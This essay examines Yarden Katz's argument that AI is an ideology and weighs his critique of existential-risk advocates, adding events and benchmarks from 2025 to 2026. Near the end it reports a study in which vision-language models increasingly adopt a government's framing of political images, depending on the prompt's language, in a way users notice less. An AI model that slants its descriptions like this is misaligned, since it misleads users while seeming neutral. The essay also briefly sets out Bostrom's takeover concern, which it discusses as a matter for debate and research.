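# Yarden Katz's critique of existential-risk organizations and AI safety discourse

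## Katz and the argument that AI is an ideology

Yarden Katz, who trained in cognitive science and has worked in biology, argues that "artificial intelligence" (AI) is an ideology rather than any one technology. Katz describes it as a loose and changing set of ideas that armies, companies and universities use to advance their interests. The argument covers both people who promise abundance from AI and people who warn that it could wipe out humanity, since both groups speak of AI as a single powerful force. Katz set out the argument in a preprint, *Manufacturing an Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017), and at greater length in a book, *Artificial Whiteness* (2020).

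Katz did AI research early in his career. Some of the earliest papers on his *Publications* list concern description logics, formal languages for storing facts so that a computer can draw conclusions from them. He received a PhD in brain and cognitive sciences from MIT in 2014, then held a fellowship in systems biology at Harvard Medical School, according to the author note on Fishpond's page for *Artificial Whiteness*. He now teaches at the University of Michigan, according to his CounterPunch contributor page, *Yarden Azoulay Katz*. Most of the later writing he lists at Michigan concerns Palestine, Zionism and the politics of science, but he returned to AI in a 2025 article with Justin Podur. They argue in its title that Zionism, not "AI", powers what they call the genocide in Palestine.

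The book has three parts. Part one follows AI from the military-funded laboratories of the 1950s and 1960s to its corporate revival in the 2010s. Part two examines the picture of the human mind that AI researchers have built into their systems, including three false claims that Katz calls "epistemic forgeries", and compares AI with whiteness. Part three looks at dissenters within the field and at ways to refuse AI altogether.

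### The terms of the dispute

Katz objects to warnings about existential risk and superintelligence. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom connects the two ideas, arguing that such a machine could gain control of the future and that great intelligence would not by itself give it humane goals. He concludes that people need to work out how to control it before anyone builds it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded in 2014, campaigns and funds research to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other powerful technologies.

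AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at keeping advanced AI from causing catastrophe, including through loss of human control. AI ethics deals with the harms of systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and labor exploitation. The two camps often disagree about priorities. Katz disagrees with both because they accept that AI is a real thing that ought to be made safe or fair.

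### The rebranding thesis

Katz first argues that AI is a rebranding of "big data", the statistical analysis of very large stores of records, which companies promoted in the early 2010s. According to Katz, much the same work then took the name AI, which came to stand for "a confused mix of terms" that also included machine learning and deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data). He holds that large technology companies drove the change and that it suited them because Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance had damaged big data's reputation. He offers three pieces of evidence for the rebranding.

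Katz counted how often "artificial intelligence" and "big data" appeared from 1980 to 2016 in Factiva, a database of news and other publications, and repeated the count for *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* alone. Mentions of AI rose in the mid-1980s, surged again from the late 2000s and climbed most sharply in 2013, after "big data" was already popular. Katz did not divide the counts by the number of articles, and an archive that takes in more text each year will show more mentions of almost any phrase. He also plotted the counts on a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from ten mentions to a hundred look as large as a rise from ten thousand to a hundred thousand. The graphs are good evidence that the phrase came back into fashion, but they don't reliably show how much of the coverage it took up.

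The share of papers at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that used the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the abstract or main text roughly doubled between 2005 and 2015. Because this figure is a percentage, it avoids the problem of a growing archive. However, a paper that uses the phrase once in passing counts as much as one that presents its whole method as AI.

Katz also lists eleven academics whom Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Uber and Twitter recruited to head AI laboratories, with the number of NIPS papers each had co-written, from 5 for Craig Boutilier to 58 for Geoffrey Hinton. Katz describes the list as a subset and the paper count as a "crude indicator" of shared interests with the NIPS community. The list still supports an important part of the thesis, that "AI" had come to refer mainly to machine learning. These companies staffed their "AI" laboratories largely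 from a community that specialized in machine learning, while older branches of AI such as knowledge representation, the area of Katz's own early papers, attracted little corporate interest.

The reason for the change is harder to establish. None of the three measures records anyone's decision, and the dates only partly fit the Snowden explanation. The phrase was spreading at NIPS and in the press years before the leaks, so they cannot have started the trend, though they may have sped it up. The jump in 2013 also has a rival explanation. In 2012 Hinton and two students won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a deep neural network, and Google bought their start-up the following year. Companies that saw those results had an ordinary commercial reason to hire such people and to advertise that they had done so.

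Katz concedes that a clear answer about the label's appeal is "hard to find". He doubts that better computers explain it, and cites the computer scientist Seymour Papert, who noticed in 1988 that enthusiasts were explaining an earlier revival of neural networks the same way. Papert thought faster machines had played some part but that the enthusiasm also needed a sociological explanation. His point is a fair warning against purely technical histories, but it isn't evidence of a corporate plan. Showing that would require internal records, or a set of projects that changed their names while the work stayed the same.

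Katz does have that more direct kind of evidence for the field's early decades. Katz recounts that John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" for a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College partly to avoid association with cybernetics, the neighboring study of feedback in animals and machines, and with its leading figure, Norbert Wiener. The name proved valuable. Heinz von Foerster, who ran a cybernetics project at the University of Illinois, recalled officials telling him that they could not fund him as long as he was "not interested in intelligence". Another cybernetician, Stafford Beer, called AI "a con trick" for raising Pentagon money to do what his own colleagues were already doing. Both men had lost out to AI and had reason to be bitter. But grant records that Katz obtained from the Pentagon's research agency show that essentially all of its AI grants went to MIT and Stanford until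 the early 1970s.

Others have argued for the rebranding thesis without relying on Katz's wider theory. Dave Karpf, in *On "Trusting the Data" and the specter of AI-induced decision paralysis*, calls predictive AI "just a rebrand" of the big data hype of ten to fifteen years earlier. A reader can accept this thesis and still reject all of Katz's claims about race.

### AI as a technology of whiteness

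The comparison in the book's title draws on the political theorist Cedric Robinson's study of what he called racial regimes. Robinson held that a society built on white supremacy is unstable because conditions change, people resist, and the old justifications for the racial order stop working. Those who benefit from that order then assemble new justifications from whatever they can find in science, law and scholarship, creating a "makeshift patchwork". The pieces can be false or contradict one another and still justify the racial order. Katz counts eugenics and anthropometry (the measurement of bodies in order to rank races) among these pieces, along with AI.

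Katz uses "whiteness" to mean an ideology of racial hierarchy whose content keeps changing to preserve relations of power. He illustrates this with his grandfather, Roger Azoulay, a dark-skinned Jew from Oran in Algeria who told the authorities that he came from "Oran, France". In Palestine in 1949, the Jewish community did not regard Azoulay as white, and people there had slurs for men like him. He rose in the community's esteem, while the ranking itself survived, by marrying a blonde woman, opening a respected shop and openly despising those who ranked below him.

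Katz then argues that AI works as a tool of a racial order. Institutions use it, he says, to sanction the taking of land and to make surveillance and mass imprisonment seem natural. He also calls AI "isomorphic to whiteness", using the mathematical term for things that share a structure, because both are "nebulous and hollow" and shift with the aims of empire and capital. In the 1970s researchers pictured the mind as a machine for manipulating symbols, but by about 1990 they favored the picture of an engine for statistical inference. Katz argues that the political aims stayed constant through the change. Public Books' *The Manifest Destiny of Computing* cites a survey from the book in which practitioners in the early 1980s gave 143 definitions of AI.

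However, many terms are both vague and useful to the powerful, such as "national security" and "development". For the comparison to show something particular about AI, it needs a closer tie to race.

The most solid tie is the history of the word "intelligence". Katz notes that American psychologists tested more than 1.7 million soldiers during the First World War and sorted them into five grades, and that AI developed in close contact with psychology. The preprint also cites Alison Adam, who wrote a study of gender and AI and worked out from the records that the experimental subjects behind Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's "unified" theory of cognition were all male undergraduates at the researchers' own university. Evidence like this shows that researchers took a narrow group of people as the measure of thought in general. It has little bearing on the label's vagueness, the feature Katz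 compares with whiteness.

Katz also suggests that people with careers in AI respond to basic questions about it with a kind of "white fragility". This is weak support for his claim that AI is an ideology, because every field has defensive experts, and if objections are treated as symptoms of fragility, no objection can count against the claim.

Much therefore rests on one strong claim, which Gregory Laynor quotes in a review for *Information & Culture*. Katz writes that what AI means, and why it keeps changing, comes "only from the need to maintain relations of power", just as with whiteness. This is plausible for whiteness, since no biological fact determines who is white. But AI also changes because some methods recognize speech or translate text better than others, and researchers tend to abandon the ones that fail. The military may fund this research for bad reasons, but the improvement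 is still real. Katz has good grounds for saying that patrons shaped AI and that racial thinking shaped the idea of intelligence it inherited, but his evidence doesn't show that maintaining power is the only reason AI changes.

### Why Katz proposes refusal

Katz thinks reformers of AI are wrong to assume that there is a technology that better people or better rules could put to better use. If AI is a patchwork that absorbs each new criticism, reforms give it more material, and Katz says that AI ethics institutes have done this by lending the field a progressive appearance. He also borrows a warning from Edward Said, the critic of Western writing about the Orient, that an ideology that expresses power will not "simply blow away" when someone exposes its errors.

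Katz advocates refusal, which means rejecting AI and the institutions behind it. The idea comes from the anthropologist Audra Simpson's *Mohawk Interruptus*, a study of Mohawks who refuse to accept the authority of the Canadian and American states. In an October 2020 interview with Roberto Sirvent for *Black Agenda Report*, Katz said that people could join existing struggles against the projects the industry promotes and redirect its resources to repairing the damage, instead of trying to "fix" AI.

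Facial recognition is the clearest case. In *AI, whiteness, and capitalism*, an interview with DigiLabour, Katz says that experts at first wanted systems that made fewer errors on Black women's faces, while activists in several cities wanted no facial recognition at all. He says the experts later came to support bans. Laynor cites another example from the book, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, whose members research police data collection in Los Angeles and organize against predictive policing. Katz deliberately gives few specifics beyond such cases. He told DigiLabour that committed groups should work out the details and might also ask whether computation should exist at all.

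Supporting a ban on police facial recognition requires accepting far less than Katz's full theory, though. Someone can support the ban and still believe that AI is a real and often useful technology. Rejecting AI as a whole also requires accepting that nothing the label covers is worth keeping, and the argument for that claim is the most ambitious version of Katz's comparison between AI and whiteness.

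### Reception

*Artificial Whiteness* has been translated into Japanese and Portuguese, and its reviewers have been friendly. Laynor admits that turning to Toni Morrison and Herman Melville to explain AI "might seem outlandish" but calls the result a much-needed challenge to the mystique of the label "AI". Jasmine Clark, a librarian at Temple University who reviewed the book in 2021, recommends it to other librarians. The main lesson she draws from it is about universities, whose researchers, in her reading, show only performative concern for ethics while they compete for funding. A review in Public Books finds the parallel with whiteness convincing. None of the three reviewers examines the evidence for the rebranding or asks what would count against the comparison.

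Hostile reviews of Katz's book are hard to find, but a paper with a similar title drew criticism. *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, argues that people imagine and depict intelligent machines as White, in stock images and films as well as in actual robots and chatbots. Its claim is about pictures and expectations, while Katz's is about institutions and the uses of a concept. Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) mocked Cave and Dihal for relying on 39 images, pointed to the many Indian and Chinese people who work in the field, and defined AI as "the automation of mathematics and logic".

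The point about staffing would not trouble Katz, who does not think whiteness is a matter of who is on staff, and the definition is simply an assertion of what he denies. The complaint about selection is more serious, because Katz describes his history of the field as "an illustrative tour, not a systematic review". Such a tour can establish that military and corporate patrons bent AI to their purposes many times, but not how much of the field's work they left alone.

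## What Katz says about the Future of Life Institute, Musk, Tegmark and Bostrom

Katz says little about the people and organizations best known for warning of existential risk. He mentions the Future of Life Institute only in a footnote in the preprint and an endnote in the book. In both texts, he mentions Bostrom for a remark about education. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX and an early donor to the institute, appears mainly for two alarming quotations. Tegmark gets the most attention, mostly for what he writes about jobs, slavery and the settlement of space in *Life 3.0* (2017), his bestseller on the future of AI.

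### The passages on extinction

The book's index has no entry for existential risk or superintelligence, and Katz raises both subjects only in passing. He mentions media reports in the introduction that AI might "kill all of us". Later he describes a 2014 *New York Times* article about Google's purchase of the AI company DeepMind. The article ends with a DeepMind cofounder's remark that a superintelligent machine that wanted to get rid of humanity would do so "pretty efficiently". Katz criticizes the article for leaving out surveillance.

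Katz's fullest passage is in his discussion of the false claim that AI surpasses human thought. He mentions billionaires who have bought hideouts in New Zealand in case of disasters including "rampaging AI". He also quotes Musk, who said that AI researchers were "summoning the demon" and called AI "our biggest existential threat". Katz treats such talk as a sign that experts tacitly agree that AI has transformative powers. He says this agreement lets commentators make fantastic claims without pointing to any actual system.

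Katz also cites a survey Tegmark reported, in which AI practitioners gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040–50 and a 75 percent chance that superintelligence would follow within thirty years. Katz thinks the practitioners disagree very little, and that the constant forecasting makes human-level AI seem close.

None of this addresses Bostrom's argument that a machine could be far more capable than people and still lack humane goals. Katz doesn't believe that machines are approaching human thought, so he may have seen no reason to ask what would happen if they did. Neither the book nor the preprint contains a rebuttal of the case for existential risk. The preprint has even less on the subject than the book. The closest it comes is a comment that technical fields have exploited promises of "utopia (or dystopia)" before.

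### The conference and the remark about education

In the preprint, Katz argues that talk of superhuman AI lets technical experts become "the architects of society". In a footnote he gives the example of Beneficial AI 2017, a conference that the Future of Life Institute organized. He writes that many participants were AI entrepreneurs and that the organizers "banned" journalists because of how the press had covered Musk's remarks at MIT. He also writes that Musk was the main sponsor, but it is unclear whether he means of the conference or the institute.

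Katz cites *Life 3.0* for the ban, but in its first chapter Tegmark places a media ban at an earlier conference, in Puerto Rico in January 2015. He explains that the organizers kept reporters away and made attendance free to attract eminent AI researchers to a meeting on a controversial topic, run by outsiders they didn't know. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of both Skype and the institute, paid for the free attendance. The reason Katz gives also fits the 2015 meeting better, because Musk had made the "demon" remark at MIT only three months earlier.

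The 2017 conference was not fully open either. Conn (2017) explains in *Beneficial AI 2017*, on the institute's website, that the organizers honored a "FrieNDA", a friendly non-disclosure agreement, and so posted talks only with approval. Katz therefore has a point about secrecy, but he seems to have attributed the ban to the wrong meeting. Conn also describes a more mixed group than Katz does, with academics and specialists in economics, law, ethics and philosophy as well as people from industry. It was still a gathering of experts, and Conn mentions no workers or members of heavily policed communities, whom Katz would want to hear from.

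Katz's case against Bostrom is weaker. He pairs Bostrom with the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that people would have to augment their brains to stay relevant beside superintelligent machines, partly because retraining takes time. Katz says Bostrom "likewise discounts education" when he calls it "probably subject to diminishing returns". Katz presents both men as repeating the old market advice that individuals must adapt or fall behind.

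Katz is right that Koch was writing about how people could keep up with AI. Bostrom, however, was comparing routes to much greater intelligence, including better nutrition, better schooling and machines, and asking how much further each could go. A person can doubt that schools will produce a superintelligence and still want to spend far more on them. Katz comes close to admitting this when he says that Bostrom considers education an ineffective means of acquiring superintelligence. But Katz adds that the age of AI "demanded" superintelligence of people, which turns Bostrom's comparison of methods into advice for workers.

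### Slaves, colonies and the cosmos

Katz's criticism of Tegmark's economics is stronger. According to Katz, Tegmark advises young people to choose careers that machines will be slow to take over, such as law, medicine and science. Tegmark also attributes rising inequality mainly to technology, and less to globalization and tax cuts for the rich. Katz observes that Tegmark drops the futuristic tone here and repeats standard economic opinion. This is a reasonable criticism of a book that promises to rethink everything, but it concerns Tegmark's views on wages, and someone could accept it completely and still worry about extinction.

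Katz objects most strongly to Tegmark's passage on ancient Athens. In it, he writes that Athenian citizens had leisure for democracy and art because slaves did much of the work, and asks, "Why not replace the slaves with AI-powered robots". Katz calls this a "gleeful appeal to slavery" and says that nothing shows the whiteness of AI experts more clearly.

The idea of a "digital Athens" predates Tegmark's use of it. In the interview *What was the response you received to Race Against the Machine?* (2012), a co-author of that book on automation credits the phrase to the other author, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, and immediately adds, "I don't want human slaves". Brynjolfsson attended the Puerto Rico conference, and Tegmark was repeating a line of his that had been around for at least five years. Katz says that "several commentators" have embraced the vision, but his note cites only Tegmark.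 Public Books then dropped Tegmark's name and attributed the line to "one proponent of AI".

Katz's objection stands even when we know where the phrase came from. He argues that in North America the figure of the slave is always tied to race and gender, even when a speaker is thinking of Greece. He also borrows a more practical point from the critics Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, which holds however kindly the speaker meant the comparison. People have to design, build and maintain the machines, so a picture of labor without laborers hides their work.

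The comparison can also be a warning to workers about automation rather than a celebration of free labor. Katz notes that Norbert Wiener likened computers to slave labor in 1950. Wiener argued that workers who compete with slaves have to accept the conditions of slaves.

Katz calls Tegmark's account of life in three stages "a totalizing racial hierarchy". Tegmark's definitions don't support the word "racial". Life 1.0 evolves both its body and its behavior, as bacteria do. Life 2.0 still has an evolved body but can design much of its behavior through learning and culture. Life 3.0 could design both. All humans belong to the middle stage, and the scheme doesn't rank them against one another. Katz could fairly object to the software-style version numbers, which make whatever comes after humanity sound like an upgrade.

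The colonial imagery is easier to document. Tegmark writes that Europeans could conquer Africa and the Americas because they had better technology. He suggests that one superintelligent civilization might find it hard to conquer another and might instead win it over with better ideas, "leaving the assimilated better off". Katz also quotes the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expects superhuman AI to spread through the galaxy in search of resources.

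Tegmark is contrasting the future with colonial conquest here, and Katz blurs the contrast when he writes that the encounter would "recapitulate colonialist dynamics". But European empires also claimed to leave the people they absorbed better off. Tegmark uses that phrase a few lines after mentioning the conquest of Africa, and he has not thought hard about who used it before.

In a related criticism, Katz objects that Tegmark, in discussing weapons, takes inspiration from Henry Kissinger and repeats a sanitized version of his record. Tegmark recounts a dinner conversation in which Kissinger said he had persuaded President Nixon to support a ban on biological weapons because the United States was already the leading military power and had more to lose than gain from an arms race. Tegmark does borrow Kissinger's argument for restraint, which appeals to the strongest state's self-interest.

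These images are relevant to existential risk only if the idea of existential risk depends on them. Katz doesn't argue that it does, but a later critic does. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* criticizes a group of futurist movements, known by the acronym TESCREAL, that includes Bostrom's circle. According to the essay, their writings almost never consider what people outside the West might want from the future, and their ideal is a "Baconian dream of plundering the universe". The essay questions why anyone should care about failing to reach that utopia if it is not worth having.

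The question is a good one to ask about the "lost potential" part of the definition of existential risk, since someone has to say what the potential is. It has much less force against the part about extinction, because people who don't want to colonize other planets can still object to everyone dying.

### The interest claim

The interest claim is that fear of superintelligence serves the wealthy people and institutions that promote it. Katz never sets this out as a formal argument, but the preprint contains its parts. Companies and prominent researchers announce that superhuman AI is close. Somebody must then prepare society for it, and the press and the public turn to the people who build and fund the technology. Katz points to discussions of AI and society at the NIPS conference, where every panelist led a research group at a company such as Google or Facebook. Those experts then describe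 the coming world, which for Schmidhuber and Tegmark includes galactic empires, and present old policies as forecasts. The entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan, for example, proposes corporate tax cuts and a restructured Social Security system in response to automation.

Most of this evidence is about promises, since Kaplan and Schmidhuber promote a future with AI rather than warn against one. Katz extends the argument to fears about AI, arguing that the hopeful and the fearful both treat it as an immense power that experts must manage.

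*The Singularity Prophets* (Current Affairs, 2020) connects fear with money more directly. It describes Bostrom and Tegmark as "remarkably successful at seducing audiences" with the threat of an intelligence explosion, through bestsellers, podcasts and an appearance at the United Nations. It then mentions OpenAI, which Musk and Sam Altman founded to make sure advanced AI "benefits all of humanity" and which later took a billion dollars from Microsoft.

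The interest claim can mean that people who spread the fear profit from it, that they spread it because they profit, or that the fear is therefore unfounded. Katz's evidence gives fair support to the claim about profit, at least if profit includes influence, grants and invitations as well as money. It gives much less support to the claim about motive, and none to the conclusion that the fear is unfounded.

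### Did the money come first?

In the mid-2010s, many of the people with the most to gain from AI were trying to stop fear of it from spreading. If people spread that fear for gain, they should have been the keenest to spread it. Tegmark describes a long argument at a party between Musk and Google's cofounder Larry Page, who worried that "AI paranoia" would delay a digital utopia. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, told Tegmark that worrying about AI risk could slow the field down. Tegmark adds that some AI researchers kept quiet about their concerns so that colleagues wouldn't think them alarmist. Tegmark has a stake in the debate, but Ng said much the same in public when he compared fear of killer robots to worry about overpopulation on Mars.

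The warnings also predate the AI boom. Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good raised similar concerns more than half a century earlier, when nobody had an AI product to promote. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, years before the corporate revival that Katz describes. According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, he impressed the wealthy donor James Martin by talking about existential risk, and a small part of Martin's gift of more than £70 million to the university provided the institute's seed money. This supports Katz's broader suspicion that wealthy patrons decide which big questions get an institute, but it doesn't show that Martin or Bostrom expected to make money from AI.

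The Future of Life Institute has a similar history. Its founders held their first meeting in March 2014 with about thirty people from the Boston area. They agreed that their first major goal should be to make AI safety research mainstream. Musk pledged $10 million for such research at the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, nearly three years before Katz's preprint and several months before he helped found OpenAI. Katz was right that Musk was an important donor, but the founders chose their cause before his gift, so the gift can't explain the choice.

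Musk's share of the institute's income later shrank. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the institute tokens then worth about $665 million, many times Musk's original gift. So the description in Katz's book, "the Elon Musk–funded Future of Life foundation", became out of date soon after publication. The institute still depended on the very rich, but Buterin's fortune came from cryptocurrency, and he had no AI company that stood to gain from the institute's warnings.

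In that endnote, Katz also names a foundation created by the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz as another sponsor of a $5.5 million center for AI research that opened at Berkeley in 2016. Moskovitz later became one of the largest donors to AI safety research. In 2021 he invested in Anthropic, a new AI company that presented itself as focused on safety, in a round led by Tallinn. Two of the main funders of warnings about AI therefore owned part of a company that was building it.

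### What happened after Katz wrote

The investment did very well. The Associated Press reported in "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever" (November 2026) that Anthropic's stock closed its first day of trading at a price that valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Fear of AI is part of Anthropic's public identity and has helped the company attract researchers who might have refused to work elsewhere. Anthropic is therefore a strong example, in support of Katz's critique, of people who warn about a technology and grow rich from building it.

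In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter, published by the Future of Life Institute, that called on AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. That same month he founded his own AI company, xAI, which would benefit if its established rivals paused. Nobody can prove that this is why he signed, and he had been issuing similar warnings for nearly a decade. But he didn't act as though he thought building such systems was too dangerous.

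The institute's conduct is harder to explain this way. A pause would have cost the leading companies money. In October 2025 the institute went further and organized a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Such a ban would not benefit a company, even if a reputation for making something dangerously powerful might.

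The Future of Life Institute's *FLI August 2017 Newsletter* (2017) publicized an open letter in which the heads of about 100 AI and robotics companies asked the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons. The businesses involved had less to lose from this earlier campaign, since companies that don't make weapons give up little by signing such a letter. But the campaign shows that the institute opposed a military use of AI three years before Katz published a book that presents the field as serving the military.

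Safety advocates have also turned against Anthropic. In October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. Advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (October 2026). Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would have needed no license, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

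Katz's suspicion fits Anthropic in this case, since the company talks a great deal about danger but proposed rules that safety advocates thought too weak. It doesn't fit those advocates, who take the danger at least as seriously as Anthropic does and wanted stricter rules. The claim about interests is therefore more useful as a question to ask about each person or organization than as a description of everyone who fears superintelligence.

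A fear may be correct even if the people promoting it have bad motives. Insurers profit from the fear of floods, and some no doubt exaggerate the risk, but a homeowner who wants to know the risk has to look at the river. Similarly, if Musk's motives were as bad as his critics suppose, that wouldn't change how dangerous a superintelligent machine would be. To show that the fear of such machines is unfounded, Katz needs evidence about the machines.

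## Whether the critique depends on machines being weak

Katz does offer some evidence about what machines can do, most of it in the 2017 preprint. Katz wrote there that the systems people were calling AI "aren't in danger of approaching human thought". Anyone who believes this can dismiss fear of superintelligence without answering Bostrom. Machines have improved enormously since then, so the critique now has to rely on the parts that don't depend on this claim.

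### The three epistemic forgeries

According to Laynor's review, Katz's book describes three "epistemic forgeries", false claims about knowledge that he thinks have survived every change in AI's methods. The first is that AI is universal, as if its intelligence had no social context. The second is that AI surpasses human thought, a claim that Katz says reduces thought to calculation in a controlled setting, such as a game. The third is that AI arrives at knowledge on its own, as if its developers had not set the conditions.

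Only the claim about surpassing human thought is mainly about how capable machines are. A machine could outdo every living mathematician and still have learned from a particular group of people, under conditions a company chose.

### The evidence from 2017

Katz takes his evidence about games from a 2016 paper by the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and colleagues. DeepMind had built a system that learned to play Atari video games using only the screen images and the score, and its developers called its play "human-level". Lake and colleagues pointed out that it had practiced for the equivalent of about 38 days, yet a person with two hours of practice could beat it at games that required long-term planning. People can also change goals immediately, for example by trying to lose as quickly as possible, while the system would have needed retraining.

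Katz makes similar points about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat human champions at Go. Its designers built in the rules of the game, although DeepMind spoke of a "tabula rasa", and nobody had reason to expect it to play well on a board of a different size. These were fair criticisms of the publicity, but they show that two programs learned slowly or adapted badly, which is little evidence of what later programs could do. The complaint about the rules is also weaker than it sounds, since human beginners usually need someone to explain the rules too.

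Katz also tested Show and Tell himself, a Google system that writes one-sentence captions for images, using photographs in which history or politics matters. One photograph, from 1960, shows Ruby Bridges, a six-year-old African American girl, on her way to a desegregated school with US marshals beside her. Show and Tell captioned it "a group of men standing next to each other".

The caption describes the marshals accurately but leaves out the child. It also leaves out why a six-year-old needed federal officers to get to school, and the picture makes little sense without that. Katz expected people to reply that more training data would solve the problem. He argued that it wouldn't, because the system learns to match images with types of caption, and nobody can sensibly divide the world's photographs into types fine enough to include this one.

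Other captions were wrong. In one photograph, a Palestinian man at a checkpoint lifts his shirt to show an Israeli soldier that he is unarmed. Show and Tell described people on a "snow covered slope".

Katz acknowledges that he picked the photographs to make his point, and adds that Google picked flattering ones to show off the system. Seven hand-picked photographs can show that a captioning system fails in a certain way, but not how often. Katz also didn't ask people to write one-sentence captions for comparison, and some of them might have left out the history too. He says the failures merely illustrate how narrowly researchers think about intelligence, and that he isn't trying to settle whether a computer could ever think.

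### What machines could do by late 2026

The forecast has proved least accurate in mathematics. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two long-standing assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems, using an algorithm that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had discovered.

One of the problems, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to *n*², and decades of work had produced only slight improvements. Many researchers assumed that nobody could lower the exponent and used this to argue that other problems were hard too. The new algorithm lowers it to 1.9992. For the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, the exponent falls from 3 to 2.9995. The savings are too small to matter in practice,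 but they disprove both assumptions. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success.

Later that month OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle, and a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another assumption about the limits of computation.

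Katz could reply with a complaint he made in his interview with Sirvent, that AI's idea of intelligence favors "abstract puzzle-solving skills" over nearly every other part of human life. A proof is an abstract puzzle. This is a good reason not to equate mathematics with the whole of human thought, but it doesn't do much to answer Bostrom, who worries about what a machine could achieve. A machine that could plan and invent better than people might be dangerous even if it understood very little about human life.

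The proofs better support Katz when he disputes that AI reaches knowledge on its own. Claude's algorithm adapts a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, and it refutes the two assumptions only because other researchers had already proved connections between the problems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the algorithm. OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding. But human mathematicians also depend on earlier work and colleagues, so this dependence doesn't make the discoveries less real.

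Models have improved less evenly at interpreting pictures, the skill Katz tested. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to answer a question and its close variants correctly on every try. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong, so it probably exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions in general.

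The nearest modern equivalent to Katz's test is in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 25 models on things people infer from an image or a silent video, such as why someone stops chasing a bus. People answered 93.1 percent of the questions correctly, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6 percent correctly. On social questions the scores were 89.1 and 46.1 percent, and social understanding was the weakest area for 21 of the 25 models.

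Katz wrote in 2017 that people can read power in body language but that AI systems "are blind to it". GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 47 percent of the questions about social roles, norms and power. "Blind" is therefore now too strong, but the model is still far behind people.

The comparison somewhat favors people, because Guo and colleagues kept only questions on which their human reviewers agreed unanimously. The gap narrowed when models could use tools to inspect the images again. On a subset of the questions, the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 41.2 to 57.7 percent, with the largest gain on social questions. Some of its failures therefore came from missing details that it could find on a closer look.

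Models already do better than people on some visual tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 85.6 percent of questions about which objects were near one another, and people correctly answered 71.3 percent. The people and the models saw different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only a rough one.

A critique that rests on the weakness of machines can go out of date quickly. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi dismissed claims of existential risk partly because current models were "narrow, statistically trained artefacts". Less than a year later, Claude found its algorithm. That discovery doesn't show runaway self-improvement, which El Louadi also said nobody had observed, but "narrow" is no longer a good description.

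Katz's critique is less vulnerable to advances in AI because he also argues that pursuing AI can be destructive even if the technology never delivers what its promoters promise. His objections to prisons and surveillance don't depend on the machines failing, but his reason for ignoring Bostrom does.

### The view from nowhere

Katz borrows the phrase "a view from nowhere" from Alison Adam to describe the pretense that a system's knowledge belongs to nobody in particular. Google's captioning system, Show and Tell, was trained partly on captions by Flickr users and by workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Google also paid Mechanical Turk workers to grade the system's captions. The graders agreed only 65 percent of the time, and the developers averaged the scores when they differed. Katz objects that a photograph of a checkpoint may look different to a viewer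 in Ramallah than to one in London, and that averaging hides the difference.

Later evidence supports him. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, seven of them Chinese, mainly on images of subjects such as Tibet and the Hong Kong protests. Asking in Chinese instead of English roughly tripled the odds that a model would describe the subject in line with the Chinese government's account. The effect appeared in every model, including the two that weren't Chinese. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals became rarer and the government's framing became more common, which makes the slant harder for a user to notice.

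The same experiment counts against Katz's doubt that training on more captioned images would prepare a system for a photograph like the one of Ruby Bridges. The models were fairly small, yet they could already connect some famous images with their political meaning. But official framing depended on whether a model recognized the subject, and with politically iconic images it persisted even after the researchers had reduced the picture to a silhouette. A more capable model can therefore make Katz's point about viewpoint more important.

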